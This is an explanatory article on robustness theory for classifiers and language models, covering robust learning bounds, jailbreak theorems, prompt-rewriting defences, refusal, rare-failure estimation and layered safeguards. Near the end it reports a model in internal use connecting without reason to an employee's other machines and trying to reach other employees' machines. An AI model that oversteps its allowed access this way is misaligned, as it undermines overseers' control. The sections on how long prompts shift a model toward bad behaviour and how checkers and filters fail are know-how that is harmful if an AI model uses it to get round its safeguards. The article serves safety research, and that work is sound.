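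A network with the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one, plus a method called MeanSparse, holds the current record at the same ℓ∞ limit, the 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes adding the method to a network that has already had adversarial training, where it blocks small variations of each internal signal around its average. The latest gain, which is small, therefore didn't come from more data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks whose design allows proofs of robustness, reports diminishing returns from data for these networks too, with each doubling of the training set adding about 5% to the accuracy that a proof can guarantee.

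So Schmidt and colleagues were right that CIFAR-10 networks could benefit from more data. Robust accuracy has risen by 28 points since 2018, although larger networks and better training methods account for part of the gain. Training data grew far more, from 50,000 images to 300 million.

### The worst case over all tasks

The two-cloud theorem is about one task. Learning theorists usually ask how many examples are enough for every task that a given class of classifiers can handle. The standard measure of a class's richness is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but they can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

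Without an attacker, learning a class of VC dimension k to error rate r takes about k/r examples if some classifier in the class makes no errors. If none does, getting within r of the best one's error rate takes about k/r² examples. In both cases, some tasks require that many. Both figures leave out constant factors and a term for the chance of an unlucky sample.

Robust learning proved harder to analyse. In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro studied an idealised version of adversarial training, which picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training data. They showed that this method, like any other that must choose a single member of the class, can fail however much data it gets, even when the class has VC dimension 1. A vote among several members always works, but their bound on the number of examples it needs could grow exponentially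 with k, and nobody knew whether robust learning really required that many.

In August 2026, Montasser proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that about k/r examples are enough when some classifier in the class has no robust errors. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same result in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* and also matched the k/r² figure for the general case. Robustness therefore increases the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor.

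Both proofs use bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. A single classifier may be wrong on some perturbation of almost every new input. But different classifiers tend to fail on different perturbations, so the majority is usually right on any particular one.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's version trains one classifier on every possible subset of the m training examples. Suppose some classifier in the class has no robust errors on these examples. Leave out one example at a time, and let q be the number of examples on which an attacker can fool the vote of the classifiers trained without them. Their proof shows that q is at most 60k:

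1. For each of the q examples, fix one perturbation that fools the vote. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example get this perturbed input wrong.
2. By counting, at least 1/16 of all subsets then produce a classifier that is wrong on at least q/5 of the q perturbed inputs.
3. A class of VC dimension k can produce at most about (2.7q/k)^k different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from many different subsets.
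4. A classifier trained on an example is right on all of its allowed perturbations. Every subset behind that pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so.
5. For q above 60k, steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

A left-out example is statistically the same as a new one, so the average robust error on new inputs is at most about 60k/m.

This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. Linear classifiers of the kind that solve the two-cloud task have VC dimension d, which is 3,072 for images of CIFAR-10's size. In the worst case, they need a number of examples proportional to d, with or without an attacker. The two-cloud task is unusually easy and needs only one example without an attacker. An attacker raises this to the order of √d, which is still far below d. Robustness can therefore multiply the data needed for a particular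 task, but not beyond what the hardest task without an attacker requires for the same class of classifiers.

### Limits of the new theorems

The learner has to know the set of allowed perturbations in advance. A classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 has no guarantee against a rotation or a sticker.

The theorems also compare the learner only with the most robust classifier in the class. If that classifier has a robust error of 40%, the learner is guaranteed only an error close to 40%. The theorems therefore don't contradict the sphere and cube theorems, which apply to every classifier. A richer class may contain a more robust classifier, but it also raises k. Large neural networks typically have VC dimensions in the millions or more, so the bounds give no useful guarantee for 50,000 images.

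Computation may be the biggest obstacle. With only 1,000 examples, a vote over every subset would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ training runs. A random selection of subsets is enough, but the number of runs then depends on the dual VC dimension, a related measure that can be as large as 2^(k+1) − 1. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that can use the class only through such training runs can fail if it makes fewer runs than the dual VC dimension, however many examples it has. Linear classifiers need far fewer runs because their dual VC dimension is about k. Each run must also find a classifier with the fewest possible robust errors on its subset, and for neural networks adversarial training only approximates that.

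## What the limits imply for language models and other advanced AI

A classifier that is right on 99% of photographs is good enough for sorting holiday pictures, even if every picture has an adversarial example close to it. Rare errors matter much more when something is looking for them, such as an attacker or an AI system that searches through many options for one that scores well.

Suppose an AI system proposes plans, and a trained checker wrongly approves one plan in a billion. A test on a million random plans has a 99.9% chance of finding no such mistakes. A search through a trillion plans will find about a thousand, and if they get unusually high scores, the search will pick one. This is the case for worst-case reliability, meaning acceptable behaviour on every input that could arise.

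Researchers have long disagreed about whether machine learning can produce robust systems. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called this one of his two critical points of disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected training to leave odd "squiggles" in whatever a network learns, which unusual inputs would expose. Christiano guessed that large enough networks, with enough data and adversarial training, would resist adversarial perturbations.

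Some later evidence favours Christiano. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image networks to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 10, and then attacked them with changes of up to 30. (Two typical photographs of that resolution are about 130 apart.) The altered images also changed what people reported seeing when they had up to 0.8 seconds to look, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. So the robust networks relied on some of the same features as human vision. The result also implies that people have adversarial examples, which is a concern because people supply the labels used to train AI systems and approve the plans those systems propose.

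Optimists also point to image generators, which reliably draw faces with nostrils although nobody programmed that in. But these generators produce typical faces, and the worry is about searching for the face that a scoring function rates highest. Adversarial training also needs a known set of allowed perturbations and a correct label for each perturbed input, and someone defending a checker against a powerful planner has neither.

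A system can be highly skilled on average and still be unreliable in the worst case, as the game of Go shows. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, lost to opponents that researchers had trained specifically to beat it. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Go ought to be an easy case, since its rules are fixed and the winner is always clear.

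### Images that only a network recognises

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks fail because their concepts are far too broad. For each class, they studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed that threshold, then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill.

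Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a ratio of about 10. The images that an ordinary network assigns to a class with high confidence have a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the ratios are about 20 for natural images and over 130,000 for the network's, out of a possible 150,528. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, matched as broad a set of images to a string of gibberish as to "a photo of a bedroom". Nearly all of these images look like noise to people.

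Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between machine and human perception "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension. If the network's "cat" set fills almost all of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to it. Earlier theories explained adversarial examples by the dimension of the data or of the input space, which nobody can change. The dimension of the network's set depends on training, so a better training method could reduce it.

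Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250, compared with 10 for natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses).

The correlation is real, but it is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. The sampling starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change can make a network call almost any noise image a cat, the samples still vary in nearly all of those directions, so the high dimension partly reflects how close the set already is to everything. High dimension alone doesn't imply closeness either, because a tiny ball has full dimension and is far from most images. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid, raising its dimension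 to the maximum cuts the typical distance from about 22 to about 7, which is four times the ℓ2 size of a standard 8/255 attack.

Some researchers suspect that language models also have adversarial examples, with exponentially many gibberish texts that lead a model to predict any given next word. They also suggest that getting AI systems to act on human values across all possible inputs may be even harder than solving adversarial examples.

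### From images to prompts

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and a "jailbreak" is a prompt (the text a user gives the model) that gets around this training. Jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples, but the sphere and cube theorems don't apply to them directly.

Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a prompt can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. More importantly, the attacker doesn't need to stay close to a normal prompt. An attack on an image is interesting because the picture still looks the same, but a jailbreak can be any text that produces the forbidden answer. The set of allowed perturbations therefore includes every possible prompt, and with a vocabulary of 48,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁹³ prompts of just 20 tokens.

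Defenders of a language model can also use a second system to check its answers while ignoring the prompt, because instructions for a serious crime are harmful whatever prompt produced them. The same check wouldn't work on an image classifier, because its output is only a label, and "cat" looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

### If a behaviour is possible, some prompt makes it likely

The best-known limit for language models doesn't involve distance. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

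P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P(s) is the probability that the model gives to a text s, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and the good writer, and α is the bad writer's share before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. The formula applies to whole texts, so a prompt is evidence about which writer is at work. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds on the bad writer are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

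Suppose the odds in favour of the bad writer start at one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds. After 20 sentences they are about even, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad writer. The model then continues the text almost exactly as the bad writer would. Much better safety training helps little, because lowering the starting odds to one in a trillion only raises the number of sentences needed to reach even odds from 20 to 40.

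The theorem makes this precise. Give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that:

- α is greater than zero.
- The bad writer's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- In text by the bad writer, each new sentence favours that writer over the good one by more than β on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of probabilities.

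Then for any η > 0, some prompt of about (ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4)/β sentences brings the model's average score below γ + η. In the doubling example, β is ln 2, and the formula gives 26 sentences for η = 0.1.

Common protections only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (ln n)/β sentences, or about ten in the doubling example for n = 1,000. Under some further assumptions, a fixed opening instruction to behave well adds sentences roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

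Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on a Llama 2 chat model from 2023. Nobody can extract a "bad writer" from a real model, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's text. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the number they predicted from their fitted values of α and β. They also estimated that β was five times larger after safety training than before. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make a behaviour both rarer and easier to bring out.

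The mixture assumption is stronger than it sounds, so the theorem doesn't cover every behaviour that has a nonzero probability. Suppose a model writes a rude sentence one time in a million, whatever came before. No prompt makes rudeness more likely, so the model has no persistently rude component and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Real models do adapt to the text they are given, which is why the theorem plausibly applies to them.

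The evidence could also stop accumulating if the good writer can quote or discuss bad text at length, because further bad text would no longer help distinguish the two writers. The result still holds if β shrinks slowly enough. The theorem also assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that the attacker's prompt can be as long as the proof requires. Limiting prompt length could therefore protect a model with a small enough α. Wolf and colleagues recommend work on methods that steer a model's internal signals while it runs.

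### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

Later theorists have looked at defences placed around the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on "wrappers", which rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Every prompt x has a danger score f(x) and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper turns x into D(x). Their computer-checked theorem has four main premises:

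- The space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.
- Similar prompts have similar danger scores (f is continuous).
- Similar prompts get similar rewrites (D is continuous).
- The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

Under these premises, at least one rewritten prompt is not safe. For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, which is not below the threshold. The general proof works the same way at the edge of any safe region.

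This is a very small failure, because a wrapper that sends every x above 0.5 to 1 − x satisfies all four premises and lets nothing through with a score above 0.5. For clearly unsafe prompts to get through, the score must rise steeply at the edge of the safe region but change slowly in the directions in which the wrapper moves prompts. Bhatt and colleagues tested this stronger result on 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Their wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the score. The theorem predicted that three kinds would remain unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Wrappers that broke the continuity premise by jumping to a safer kind of prompt left none unsafe once they could jump far enough.

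Real systems can drop continuity easily. A filter that blocks a prompt outright treats two nearly identical prompts very differently, and in the number example it could send everything from 0.5 upwards to 0. A company can also give up the fourth premise by refusing some harmless borderline requests. Text doesn't satisfy connectedness anyway. Bhatt and colleagues prove a version for finite sets, but it shows only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Replacing every attack with a standard refusal does that. The theorem also doesn't cover safety training, checks on the model's answers or human review.

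The theorem rules out little that a company would want to build. The harder problem is estimating how dangerous a prompt is. The theorem assumes that the wrapper has each prompt's exact danger score, but a real filter has to estimate the score with a trained classifier, which makes errors.

### Refusing when in doubt

Christiano has argued that systems should aim never to do anything catastrophic, a more modest goal than being right on every input. They may still make ordinary mistakes, refuse to answer, or hand a decision to a person. Shafahi and colleagues listed "don't know" answers among the ways to escape their theorems, and the sphere example gives an idea of how much a system would lose by relying on them.

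Suppose a classifier labels points on a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1 as north or south, and answers only when a point is more than 0.1 above or below the equator. A step of 0.2 can't then change one answer to the other. But typical points are only 0.045 from the equator, so the classifier would decline to answer about 97.5% of the time. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other pair of equal-sized regions with the same gap between them would let it answer noticeably more often.

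Refusal could reduce a system's usefulness much less in practice, for two reasons. First, if normal inputs are localized and the classes are well separated, as Pal and colleagues argue for photographs, a system can refuse almost everywhere in the input space and still answer nearly all normal requests. Second, wrongly refusing is less serious than wrongly acting. If refusing is always acceptable, only the region where the system acts has to be free of catastrophic mistakes, and that region can be small.

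Wolf and colleagues' theorem still applies to a language model that decides for itself when to refuse, because refusing is one more behaviour that a prompt can shift. The theorem does not cover a separate check that permits only a short list of actions. Such a check works for a system that may only read files in one folder, for example. It helps much less with an assistant that writes software or gives advice, because someone has to recognise a catastrophic answer among billions of harmless ones. In some jobs, such as flying an aircraft, stopping halfway is also dangerous.

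### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, has worked on measuring rare failures without having to find them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a small language model ranks a particular token as the most likely next one, given inputs from a formally specified distribution, such as random strings of English words. Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

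One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias. It gave the best estimates, but it requires finding examples of the failure, as adversarial training does. The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need examples of the failure. In one version, Wu and Hilton split the model's internal signals into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling but still beat plain random sampling. Wu and Hilton are more interested in activation extrapolation for the long run, because training a model to lower such an estimate could remove failures that no search would find.

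A low estimate of the probability of bad behaviour is only as useful as the input distribution it assumes. In Wolf and colleagues' model, a 40-sentence prompt can still elicit a behaviour that has a one-in-a-trillion chance on ordinary text. With a uniform distribution over all 20-token prompts, an estimate could rule out every bad one, but only if the probability were below about 2 in 10⁹⁴. Wu and Hilton's methods would be more useful with a distribution that resembles what attackers send, but nobody knows how to specify that in advance.

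### Layers of safeguards

AI companies mostly assume that individual safeguards will fail, so they use several at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a "defense in depth" approach that contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

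Jailbreaks become more dangerous as models become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and little human direction, the model can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. A single jailbreak of such a model could do far more damage than tricking an image classifier into mislabeling a photograph.

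None of the theorems rules out layered safeguards. They limit a classifier, a language model with fixed weights or a smooth wrapper, while a layered system can also block, disconnect or call a person. But multiplying the safeguards' miss rates underestimates how many attacks will get through. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks would all miss the same attack one time in a million if their errors were independent. Safeguards built from similar networks may well share errors, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and an attacker who can test prompts against the whole system will look for ones that pass all three.

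OpenAI has reported an encouraging test in which it replayed, with new monitoring, a small set of situations where a model had taken misaligned actions during internal use. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had connected without a good reason to other machines of the employee it was working for, and had tried but failed to connect to other employees' machines. The replay is good evidence about failures that had already happened, but it can't establish an upper limit on how often a determined attacker or a more capable model would find new ones.

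A safety case is meant to close that gap with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

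A safety case that depends on a model never misbehaving, whatever the prompt, would need to include an explanation of why Wolf and colleagues' assumptions fail for that model. A safety case can allow for some prompts that cause misbehavior if it is based instead on what the model can reach, how quickly someone can stop it and how much damage it could do before then. Developers still have to show that the containment works against a model that is good at finding security flaws.
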